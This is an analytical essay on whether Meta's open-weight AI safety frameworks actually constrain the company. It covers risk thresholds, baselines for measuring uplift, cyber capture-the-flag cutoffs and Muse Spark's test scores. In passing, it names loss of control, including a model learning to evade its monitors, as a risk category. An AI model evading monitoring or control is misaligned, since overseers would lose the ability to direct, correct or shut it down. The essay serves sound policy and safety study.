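# Do open-weight AI developers' safety frameworks constrain them? The criticisms, the replies and the proposed repairs

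## What are these safety frameworks, and what would it mean for one to constrain?

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

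Some developers of open-weight models, including Meta, have published safety frameworks. These are rules a developer writes for itself on how to test its most capable models for severe risks, such as helping people make biological weapons, and how to act on the results. Critics argue that the rules constrain almost nothing the developers do. Whether the critics are right depends on how the frameworks work and what counts as a constraint.

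### Open weights

Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that Meta released on October 15, 2026, is a recent example of an open-weight model (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, or rent it from one of several hosting companies. Running it at home takes two Apple Mac Studio desktops, which together have about a terabyte of memory, enough to hold the entire model. Meta also points users to software for training the model further.

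Three facts about such a release matter for safety rules. The first is that anyone can modify the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further to weaken or remove the refusals, or to add new skills. Under the April 2026 version of Meta's safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company tests the safeguards of a model that stays on its servers against people who can only send it cleverly worded requests. For an open-weight release, the company also considers attackers who can train the model further.

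The developer also cannot monitor or control how people use the model when it runs on someone else's computer. A company that hosts a model can log and limit requests, check who sends them and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Third-party hosts may apply their own controls, but users can avoid these by downloading the weights.

The release of open weights also can't be undone. A company that hosts its model can add a filter or switch the model off if it discovers a dangerous flaw. A publisher of open weights can delete the download page and issue a safer version, but the copies already made keep working. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company with two open-weight models of its own, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible and the risks of misuse are real. The company still favors openness because safe open-weight models let many people take part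 in AI development and safety work, and let outsiders inspect the choices made in training. It proposes releasing in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports.

Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, so safety depends almost entirely on the decision to release them. Tests after release can improve the next decision, but they come too late for the model already released.

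### The Seoul commitments and Meta's three frameworks

Safety frameworks became common after a summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement announced by the British and South Korean governments. A few developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already written frameworks. Each signatory agreed to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds in its framework, meaning levels of assessed risk at which it would have to act. It would also commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The agreement carries no penalties, and each company sets its own thresholds.

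Meta, one of the signatories, published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. Meta (2025) presented it in the framework's opening lines as following from the Seoul commitments.

Meta renamed its framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in a second version dated April 7, 2026. The company announced it the next day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". According to the framework's change log, Meta reworded the thresholds and the actions attached to them, added loss of control as a risk category, named the executives who decide, and promised to publish preparedness reports, which describe a model's risk tests, safeguards and release decision. Meta published the first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, with the announcement. In it, the company found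 that the remaining risk of offering its Muse Spark model in the Meta AI assistant was acceptable.

By October 2026 Meta was using a third name. In its post on Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still applied the April framework on July 9, so the change probably came between July and October. Meta did not explain in the October post how the newly named framework differs from the April one, so the April thresholds are not necessarily the ones Muse Spark Open had to meet.

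### How a framework works

Meta's framework covers only some of the models the company trains. In 2025 it covered forthcoming models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. The April 2026 version covers any model that Meta trains with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also covers models that are reasonably likely to be more capable, in one of the framework's areas of risk, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, and models that probably match one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

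For the models that qualify, Meta starts from the harm and works backwards. It first lists catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent. Both versions admit an outcome to the list only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome, and can define at least one scenario along that chain that it can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
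- Net new: nobody can bring about the outcome at present, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the catastrophic effects at once, or could not feasibly prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

The criteria exclude some harms before anyone tests a model. A harm that builds up slowly and that society can partly repair does not meet the last criterion, however large it becomes. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fall outside the framework for this reason and assigns them to its other safety processes.

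Meta also changed the "net new" criterion between the versions. In 2025 it compared the outcome with what people could do using "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already on the market. If so, each dangerous model that anyone released would make the next one look less new. In the April 2026 version, Meta compares the outcome with what people could do without access to general-purpose AI. In the same version, however, Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment comparing people who have the new model with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model, and in such a study it will shrink as existing models improve.

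An example from the April 2026 version shows the next steps. One listed outcome is that an AI system finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software that its makers do not know about, causing mass casualties or significant financial loss. For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe how a model could help bring it about. In this case, the AI system finds and exploits flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without advanced AI. Meta then derives the abilities a model would need for the scenario, which here means reliably finding and exploiting weaknesses in large, real bodies of code.

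Meta then tests the model, beginning with simple hacking puzzles that each have a single target and few defenses. The model gets ten attempts at each puzzle. If its success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower" and stops there. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high", holds back the planned deployment and moves on to realistic tasks. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in a widely used program. Such cutoffs were a change from 2025, when Meta held that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive figures for uplift and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

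The rating determines what Meta has to do. Both versions have three levels, but the tests and the actions differ.

| Level | February 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Action: stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Action: continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only if proven safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
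| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. Action: do not release; reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Action: deploy only if proven safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. Action: release. | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Action: deploy. |

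The table's meaning depends mostly on two phrases, which Meta defines in the April 2026 version. A model uniquely enables an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor" in it, and substantially contributes if it is "a material factor". Critics doubt that any model could meet the first, stricter test.

Meta's 2025 labels sound more final than the procedures behind them. "Stop development" began with a pause, during which Meta would try to mitigate the risk and look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found such barriers, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. If it found none, development would wait until Meta had adequate safeguards. Under "Do not release", Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate, the level at which it releases models.

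In the April 2026 version, the main rating describes the model before Meta adds mitigations, which are safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its outputs. A second assessment covers the residual risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Muse Spark 1.1 went through both. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model reached the high level for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. After adding several layers of safeguards, the company rated the residual risk as moderate or lower in every area and released the model.

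### What it would mean to constrain

A framework constrains a developer if it makes the developer act differently than it otherwise would. Compliance alone does not show this, because a company that never intended to publish a model with advanced knowledge of biological weapons gives up nothing by keeping a promise not to. A framework can also have an effect when no model reaches a threshold, if it leads the company to start testing earlier or to delay a launch until the tests are finished. A company that offers a model only through its own servers, when it would otherwise have published the weights, has also changed its behavior substantially, even though it did not cancel the model.

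Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the framework. The safeguards on Muse Spark 1.1 are equally consistent with the framework forcing Meta to build them and with Meta building them anyway, to protect its reputation or satisfy regulators. Better evidence would be a burdensome step that the company took because of a particular rule, but such evidence is rare for any voluntary policy. It therefore also makes sense to ask whether the framework, as Meta wrote it, could constrain the company at all. To do so, it needs five things, and a gap in any one of them can leave the developer free to do what it had planned.

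1. The trigger has to be reachable. A threshold has no effect if no model could ever meet it, or if the company could recognize that a model had met it only after the disaster. Clear measurements help. A model either reaches 75 percent on a set of hacking puzzles or it does not, whereas two honest experts could disagree about whether it would be a "material factor" in an attack.

2. The framework has to cover the relevant risks. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested. The February 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, was not among its categories. Evidence that a model was learning to evade its monitors would not have raised the model's rating unless Meta had first added a new outcome to the list.

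3. The safeguards have to hold. Both versions allow a release once mitigations have lowered the risk, so a weak safeguard that passes the company's checks turns a prohibition into a permission. With open weights the safeguards also have to survive users who retrain the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight.

4. The person who decides must not be able to waive the rule. In 2025 Meta gave the decision on release to "a leadership team". In April 2026 Meta gave it to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer. In both cases the people who apply the rule work for the company that stands to gain from the release, and the company can rewrite the framework. A rule of this kind can still guide routine decisions. The doubt concerns the rare case in which following it would cost the company a great deal.

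5. People outside the company have to be able to check. They need some way of finding out whether the developer ran the tests properly and did what the results required. Meta's preparedness reports provide part of this, although Meta writes them and may redact them to protect trade secrets. Open weights provide another part, since anyone can test a published model, and in both versions of the framework Meta counts this among the benefits of openness. But outsiders can run those tests only once the weights are public. If they find that Meta rated a model too low, they can expose the mistake, and the model will stay in circulation.

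## Does requiring that a model "uniquely enable" catastrophe put the threshold out of reach?

Critics of Meta's 2025 framework have concentrated on the phrase "uniquely enable". They object that if a model counts as dangerous only when nothing else could do the same harm, perhaps no model will ever count. This is a good objection to Meta's rule for stopping development, but a much weaker one to its rule for withholding a release, which used a lower test, "significant uplift". The problem with the lower test was that Meta could compare a new model with models already on the market, so each dangerous release could make the next one easier to approve.

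### What the 2025 test required

Meta's 2025 framework reserved the critical level for models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Meta explained the phrase in the glossary of version 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to July 14, 2025. A model reached the critical level if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test. Under this test, a dropped match causes a fire if there would have been no fire without it.

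Meta chose such a demanding test because much dangerous knowledge is also ordinary science. A model that knows biology as well as a doctoral student does is useful to doctoral students, and a rule that blocked every such model would block a lot of harmless work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the same reason in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes thresholds based on outcomes as an attempt to accommodate technology with both good and bad uses.

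Meta's own argument for the test has a gap, however. Each threat scenario in 2025 described one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if its model did not uniquely enable that part, the part would remain a barrier, and nobody could use the model to bring about the catastrophe. This is true if the model cannot do the task, but not if both the model and something else can do it, because then the barrier has already gone. Meta was probably thinking about whether a model could carry out a scenario at all, and less about rivals, but the definition it published makes the test depend on "this particular model".

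The critical rating was also easy to lose, because a model had to get past every barrier Meta could identify on the path. If Meta found another barrier, the model could drop to the high level.

### The Center for AI Policy's objections

*Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (Center for AI Policy, February 6, 2025) criticized the wording three days after Meta published the framework. The center, which wanted binding safety evaluations in the United States, found it unclear whether Meta's model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model could also carry it out, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. It also objected that a model had to have all of the enabling capabilities for a threat, so a model that helped with only one important step would not meet the threshold.

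The glossary in version 1.1 answers the question about rival models in the way the center feared. If attackers could use another model just as easily, the scenario would occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model would not count as uniquely enabling it. It is less clear how Meta would have applied this definition. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) quote it in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* but still cannot tell how the company puts it into practice.

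The objection about capabilities is partly right. Meta's first round of tests checked whether a model had all the capabilities that a scenario required. This makes sense for a model working alone, since Meta defined enabling capabilities as the essential ones. But attackers have their own capabilities. In one of Meta's scenarios, a skilled and well-funded group makes a biological agent more dangerous. The example capabilities are doctoral-level knowledge of the field and the use of biological design tools. A model with the knowledge but no skill with the tools would not have met Meta's test for enabling the scenario, even though a group that already knew how to use the tools would need only the knowledge. Attackers can also combine models, and Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

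The center nevertheless overstated the rule. The check for all the capabilities decided whether Meta would go on to test for unique enablement, the standard for the critical level. A model reached the high level if it "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" needed for a catastrophe, and a model that helped greatly with a single important step could qualify. But Meta might not have tested closely enough to identify such a model. If a model did poorly on the first round of tests, Meta planned to continue training it and watch how its abilities developed. Meta wrote only that its deeper evaluations "may include" uplift studies.

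### Stopping development and blocking release

Unique enablement was the test for stopping development, but significant uplift was enough to block a release. Suppose a model made untrained people much better at growing a dangerous pathogen, but they still could not finish a weapon. The model would be rated high risk rather than critical, and Meta could not release it without first reducing the risk.

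Critics often merge these rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In one passage they write that Meta's threshold triggers only if a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, as if Meta had a single threshold. Elsewhere they are more exact, connecting the phrase with Meta's promise to halt development. They rank that promise among the clearest in the industry but object that it defines risk relative to existing capabilities instead of absolute harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes the judgment that Meta's trigger for mitigation is "set too high". If this refers to unique enablement, the criticism is mistaken, because Meta required mitigations from the high level upwards.

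Meta's own wording contributed to the confusion. In the framework's introduction, Meta wrote that it defined its "thresholds", in the plural, by how far a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, but two sentences later it defined the high and moderate levels by uplift.

The criticism that "uniquely enable" put the release threshold out of reach therefore fails. That threshold matters most for open-weight models because nobody can undo a release. The critics' best argument is about the rule for stopping development, which matters less as long as the weights stay private.

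That rule was certainly weak. Some early readers of the framework noticed that Meta could avoid ever stopping. A model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the company could propose a narrower deployment, or add safeguards heavy enough to make the model much less useful. But if Meta had planned to publish the weights, a narrower deployment would mean keeping them private, which is itself a constraint on an open-weight developer.

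The defense of the release rule has limits too. Meta wrote that it would weigh both risks and benefits in deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level, which includes high-risk models. The threshold table reads "Do not release" for high-risk models, and Meta wrote elsewhere that it would not release them externally, so the natural reading is that benefits could not override the ban. Still, a company that wanted to publish a useful but dangerous model could have quoted the sentence about benefits in its favor. The threshold was within reach, but because Meta set no figure for how much uplift was significant, an outsider could not have shown that a particular model had reached it.

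Another early objection was that the critical level was instead too easy to reach, leaving nothing for the high level to cover. Under the "net new" criterion, an outcome could count as new merely because nobody could yet achieve it at the stated cost. If an attack is already possible but expensive, a model that makes it cheaper provides uplift. The model also makes the attack possible for the first time on a smaller budget, which looks like unique enablement. By this argument, any significant uplift would count as critical.

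Meta's scenarios answer part of the objection by comparing the cost of an attack with existing prices. In the cyber scenarios, the attack had to cost "significantly less" than the same service on the black market, or take only a short time. A model that cut the cost by a tenth would give some uplift without meeting the cost condition. The line between the high and critical levels is still vague, since Meta used "significant" or "significantly" in describing both without defining either word. The distinction matters mainly for training, which Meta could continue at the high level but had to pause at the critical one, since both levels blocked release.

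### Unique compared with what?

Any claim about uniqueness or uplift needs a baseline against which to measure a model's effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), an early statement of this difficulty, asks whether the baseline should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own systems or only its competitors'. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the main options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper says developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use.

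**No AI.** With a pre-AI baseline, a model meets the test if attackers can carry out the scenario with it but could not with textbooks, search engines and ordinary software alone. A model can reach this threshold, and the threshold stays in place as the industry advances because other companies' releases don't affect it.

Meta's defenders have some support for reading the framework this way. The company wanted "somewhat durable" thresholds, and a comparison that moved with every new model would not be durable. The April 2026 wording of Meta's "net new" criterion also supports this reading, because it leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. If that wording only spelled out what the company had always meant, the 2025 framework was firmer than its critics thought.

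But Meta used "net new" only to choose which outcomes to list, not to rate models. It could have listed an outcome because nobody could achieve it without AI, and then found that its own model did not uniquely enable it because another company's model could enable it too.

Suppose two companies publish equally capable open models, A and B, and attackers could use either to carry out a scenario. Attackers without one model would use the other, so neither passes the but-for test, even though the attack would fail if neither were available. If A came out first, it was unique at the time and a rule like Meta's should have covered it, but the rule would not cover B.

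If two companies' models are both still in development, each company can cite the other's expected release to argue that its own model would not uniquely enable catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a company that takes rivals' future systems into account may behave recklessly because it expects its rivals to.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a deadly cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its contribution. Some legal systems abandon the but-for test in such cases and hold every company liable.

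Other developers treat a rival's dangerous model as grounds for an exception to their rules. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It first had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Meta built the comparison with rivals into the definition of its critical level, so a model with an equal rival was not critical and Meta had no such conditions to meet.

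A rival model should count against uniqueness only if attackers can use it. A hosted model that refuses dangerous requests and bans the people who make them is a poor substitute for an open model whose refusals anyone can remove. The owner of a hosted model can also withdraw or fix it. If Meta published an open model because a hosted rival was equally dangerous, and the rival's owner fixed the problem a month later, Meta's model would become unique and nobody could recall it.

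*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from this difference that a developer should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more favorable to comparison. It recommends measuring open models against existing tools and proprietary models, on the grounds that a model adds little risk if it only duplicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it cautions that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow.

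The center's example of human experts who could design a bioweapon is a weaker objection to Meta's test than its example of a rival model, because Meta wrote its scenarios around particular kinds of attackers. One scenario concerns small groups with low or moderate skill who learn to carry out complex chemical and biological work. Experts elsewhere do not help such a group, so a model could still uniquely enable it. The scenario about finding software flaws also allows for experts, because a model can meet it by doing their work much more cheaply or quickly.

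The test is harder to meet when the attackers are experts. In another scenario, a well-funded group of highly skilled people produces a dangerous biological agent on a large scale. Such a group might succeed without AI, only more slowly, in which case no model would be essential. Meta avoided this difficulty in its scenario about entirely new biological agents by asking whether a model could "meaningfully accelerate" the work, because a model can be essential to that acceleration even if the attackers could eventually make the weapon without it.

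### The baseline for significant uplift

The release threshold depended on comparison with a baseline, not on uniqueness. In version 1.1, as in the April 2026 version, the comparison group in an uplift study could use existing AI models. A new model that was only as helpful to attackers as one they already had would therefore show little or no uplift, and Meta could rate it moderate and release it.

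The definitions also left out models that enabled a scenario, but not uniquely. A model was critical if it uniquely enabled a scenario, and high if it gave significant uplift but did not enable any scenario. A cautious reviewer would treat a model that fell between the two as at least high, but a reviewer who relied on the uplift study could call it moderate, since people with existing models would do just as well.

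Meta did not require an uplift study for every model, and its reviewers could have used a stricter comparison. The critics' strongest remaining point about the 2025 thresholds is that the text did not require them to. The first model to give attackers substantial help could therefore reach the high level, while a later model of equal strength might not.

The baseline for the cyber scenarios could also move, because all three compared the cost of an attack with black-market prices. If criminals use AI to work more cheaply, those prices fall, and the next model has to make attacks even cheaper before it counts as dangerous. In April 2026, Meta replaced the black-market baseline with costs in a world without frontier AI.

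### An illustrative example: six releases

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group planning an attack has a 2 percent chance of success without AI and a 10 percent chance with existing open models. Developers then release six more open models, one after another, and each raises the chance by 3 percentage points. Every developer follows the same rule, which forbids releasing a model that would raise the chance by more than 5 points from its level at the time.

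| Situation | Chance of success | Added by this release | Total above no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | | |
| Existing open models | 10% | | 8 points |
| After release 1 | 13% | 3 points | 11 points |
| After release 2 | 16% | 3 points | 14 points |
| After release 3 | 19% | 3 points | 17 points |
| After release 4 | 22% | 3 points | 20 points |
| After release 5 | 25% | 3 points | 23 points |
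| After release 6 | 28% | 3 points | 26 points |

The rule never blocks a release, because each one adds 3 percentage points and the threshold is 5. Yet the chance of a successful attack rises from 10 to 28 percent, fourteen times what it was without AI, without anybody breaking the rule or misreporting a result. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, in which each company correctly judges its own contribution to be small and nobody is responsible for the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the same warning and notes that developers do not share a baseline, which makes the total harder to see.

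Reporting the increase in relative terms can hide the problem further. The first release raises the chance of a successful attack from 10 to 13 percent, and the sixth raises it from 25 to 28 percent. Both add 3 percentage points, but the relative increase is 30 percent for the first and only 12 percent for the sixth. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, pointing out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

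With a pre-AI baseline, the rule would block the first release, because the group's chance would then be 11 points above the no-AI level, more than twice the limit. Meta's defenders could fairly reply that the existing models account for 8 of those points and will stay in circulation whatever Meta does. Blocking the release would prevent a 3-point increase, and the public would lose any benefit from the model. A developer could also count the total increase since a fixed date. If that date fell just after the existing open models came out, the rule would allow the first release and block the second, which would bring the total to 6 points.

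The example assumes that every new model is more useful to attackers than all the earlier ones. If the six models were equally capable, the first might raise the chance to 13 percent and the others might add almost nothing. They would add exactly nothing only if attackers knew which existing model could help them, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using several models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions will hold. Better defenses could also lower the chance between releases.

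Real developers would also struggle to measure such small steps. An uplift study would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 13 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. A study with a few dozen in each group could detect the full rise from 2 to 28 percent. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it may therefore find no significant uplift six times in a row, even if it runs every study honestly.

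## Did Meta's 2026 rewording make the thresholds easier to reach?

In April 2026 Meta made the critical level much easier to reach, at least on paper. The change to the high level, where a model needs proven safeguards before release, is harder to judge. The new wording is broader than the old in most respects, but the accompanying cybersecurity tests still come close to measuring whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself.

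### The new triggers

Meta says in the framework's change log that it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both the high and critical levels. This is true only of the critical level, because in 2025 the high level depended on significant uplift.

The critical level changed more. Much as in 2025, a model is critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. It is now also critical if its continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, for example while Meta is training it or building software around it. This second test is much easier to meet. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta counts the help a model could give before full deployment, including through theft of the weights, use inside the company or actions the model takes on its own. Read literally, this could make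 almost every high-risk model critical, since a model that would help attackers after release would also help them if they stole it. Meta seems to read the rule more narrowly, because it rated its Muse Spark model high, not critical, for these weapons before safeguards. But it does not say how likely a theft has to be before it counts.

Meta also closed the gap between the high and critical levels by making the high level cover models that enable a scenario, but not uniquely. It dropped the procedure that let a critical model move down to high if the company found another barrier on the path to catastrophe. But a critical rating now has milder consequences, because Meta once promised to halt development and can now continue it under certain conditions.

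The older route to a critical rating, through unique enablement, still has a flaw. Meta writes that its thresholds describe a model's risk before mitigation, but a model is rated critical by this route only if mitigation would fail. Meta therefore has to judge the safeguards before it can assign a rating that is supposed to ignore them. If it is confident in the safeguards, it rates a model that uniquely enables an attack as high rather than critical.

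### What counts as a material factor?

Meta still defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. But the 2026 version drops the but-for test that accompanied this definition in version 1.1 of the 2025 framework, and the change log does not mention this. An equally capable rival model therefore no longer automatically rules out a critical rating, although "essential" still suggests that nothing else would suffice.

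The test for substantial contribution is whether the model is "a material factor", which works better when rival models exist. The model that attackers use is a material factor in the attack even if they could have used a different, equally capable model.

The definition does not specify how large a contribution has to be. A model might save a team of experts a week of reading, raise a group's chance of success from 10 to 12 percent, or supply one missing step out of twenty. Meta gives no figure or worked example to show whether any of these is material. The definition also refers to an "outcome", while the thresholds refer to threat scenarios, which are paths towards an outcome. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta uses both "meaningfully contribute" and "materially enable" without explaining whether they mean the same thing.

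A smaller change, from "provides" to "could", may matter more. Under the 2025 wording, Meta would rate a model high if it "provides" significant uplift. Under the 2026 wording, it rates a model high if deployment "could" substantially contribute to a scenario, so it must rule out that possibility before rating the model moderate. Meta wrote in Muse Spark's preparedness report that it rated the model high because it could not rule out a material contribution to its chemical and biological scenarios.

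A reviewer using the 2025 test might have rated Muse Spark lower. Meta tested it on bottlenecks, the steps that are hardest for attackers, and compared it with three unnamed open models. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. The best of the open models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. Attackers who already had that model would have gained little from Muse Spark, except perhaps in chemistry, so a reviewer who measured uplift against existing models could have defended a moderate rating. The comparison is rough because these are test scores, not results from people attempting the work. It still suggests that a model can reach a threshold under the new wording that it might not have reached under the old.

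### Changes to the threat scenarios

A threshold also becomes easier to reach if the scenarios behind it become less demanding. Meta rewrote several of them in 2026.

| Scenario | 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a computer network | The model automates the whole attack on a fully patched environment with state-of-the-art security | The model substantially contributes to an attack on an environment with typical security |
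| Flaws in popular software | The software uses all the best available protections against attack | No condition on the software's protections |
| Scams | The model automates scams from start to finish | The model helps scams grow significantly by automating one or more parts of them |
| Chemical and biological work by less skilled groups | They gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex work | They gain enough scientific ability to succeed at complex work |
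| Second scenario for less skilled groups | They can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures | They can increase the impact of attacks that would otherwise do little harm |

All five changes make the thresholds easier to reach. The first matters most for ordinary organizations, few of which have state-of-the-art security. A model that could break into a typical hospital but not a well-defended bank would not have met the 2025 scenario but could meet the new one.

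Meta made the cyber scenarios more demanding in one respect. The first two outcomes now require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The 2025 text did not mention such harm for either outcome. Meta does not define "significant" here, so it is hard to tell how many attacks this excludes.

### How the cyber test works

The most exact threshold for dangerous capabilities is the 75 percent cutoff on simple hacking puzzles. These are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Some are still hard. One of Meta's examples is Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, seven of which took the first human solver more than three hours. The model gets no hints about the intermediate steps.

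Meta scores the model by a measure called pass@10, the probability that it solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance that all ten attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^10, so:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

If a model has a 13 percent chance of success on each attempt, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.87^10, or about 25 percent. Its pass@10 is therefore about 75 percent, which is Meta's cutoff, even though it fails 87 percent of the time.

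A category's score is an average over its challenges, so the measure rewards breadth more than reliability. In a category of ten challenges, a model that always solves seven and never solves the other three scores 70 percent, however many attempts it gets. That is below the cutoff, which a model with a 13 percent chance per attempt on every challenge would reach. Giving reliability less weight is reasonable for a first screening, because attackers can often try again and may need to succeed only once.

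A model that reaches the threshold in any category should go on to harder tests, but the framework appears to misstate this rule. The first of four numbered steps sends a model that scores below the threshold on to the harder tests, while the third exempts it from them. The first step probably should have read "at or above", the only reading that fits the other steps and the explanation before them. The mistake is unlikely to have changed a rating, but it is in the most precise rule Meta has written, and anyone checking the company's compliance has to guess what Meta meant.

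To confirm a high rating, Meta looks for "reliable and consistent success" on difficult, realistic challenges. One example is completing at least one attack on a corporate-scale network from start to finish, within ten attempts and without setting off any standard alarms. This fits the general rule poorly, because one success in ten attempts on one network is hardly reliable. Meta also gives no numerical test for separating high models from critical ones, in cybersecurity or its other two areas.

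The result can also depend on how Meta plans to release the model. For a model it will host, Meta adds tools and supporting software to bring out its hacking abilities. For an open-weight release, Meta also trains the model further, as an attacker could. The same model could therefore be rated moderate if Meta hosts it but high if it is released with open weights.

### Do 2026 models pass the simple tests?

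Muse Spark reached Meta's cutoff, which applies to each category separately. Meta's preparedness report includes category scores only for single attempts, but these are enough to show that the model reached the cutoff, because its chance of at least one success cannot fall when it gets more attempts. Muse Spark solved the forensics challenges in Cybench on 84.4 percent of single attempts. In Meta's own collection of 198 challenges, it scored above 75 percent on single attempts in three of the six categories. Across all categories, its pass@10 was 79.0 percent on Cybench and 86.4 percent on Meta's collection.

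Muse Spark succeeded in 65.4 percent of single attempts at Cybench challenges. With ten attempts at each challenge, its success rate rose to 79.0 percent. If every challenge had been equally hard for it, the rate would have risen to more than 99.9 percent, so the result means that the model solves many of the challenges easily and some almost never.

Scores like these depend on how the developer runs the test. Meta let the model submit up to 100 answers in each attempt. Allowing only one lowered the model's single-attempt score by 5.6 percentage points on Cybench and by 7.8 points on Meta's collection. The framework sets the 75 percent cutoff but not the number of answers allowed, so that number could determine whether a model near the cutoff reaches it. Meta's choice was cautious, since a higher score leads to more testing.

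Other companies' models are further ahead. On a version of Cybench with 37 of the 40 challenges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent on single attempts and all of them within 30 attempts. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity in its own framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI and Meta define that level differently, so this does not show how Meta would rate Astra. But models this capable can probably do far more than solve self-contained puzzles.

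The simple tests can still screen out weak models with little effort, but the rating of any leading model now depends on the harder tests. For the harder tests on network attacks, the security company Irregular gave Muse Spark ten scenarios that each required a complete attack across several computers. The model made 20 attempts at each scenario and completed none of them. It succeeded on 43.5 percent of tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger flaws in real open-source software. However, just crashing a program can count as success in CyberGym, while Meta requires a working exploit for a high rating. Meta rated the model's cyber risk moderate.

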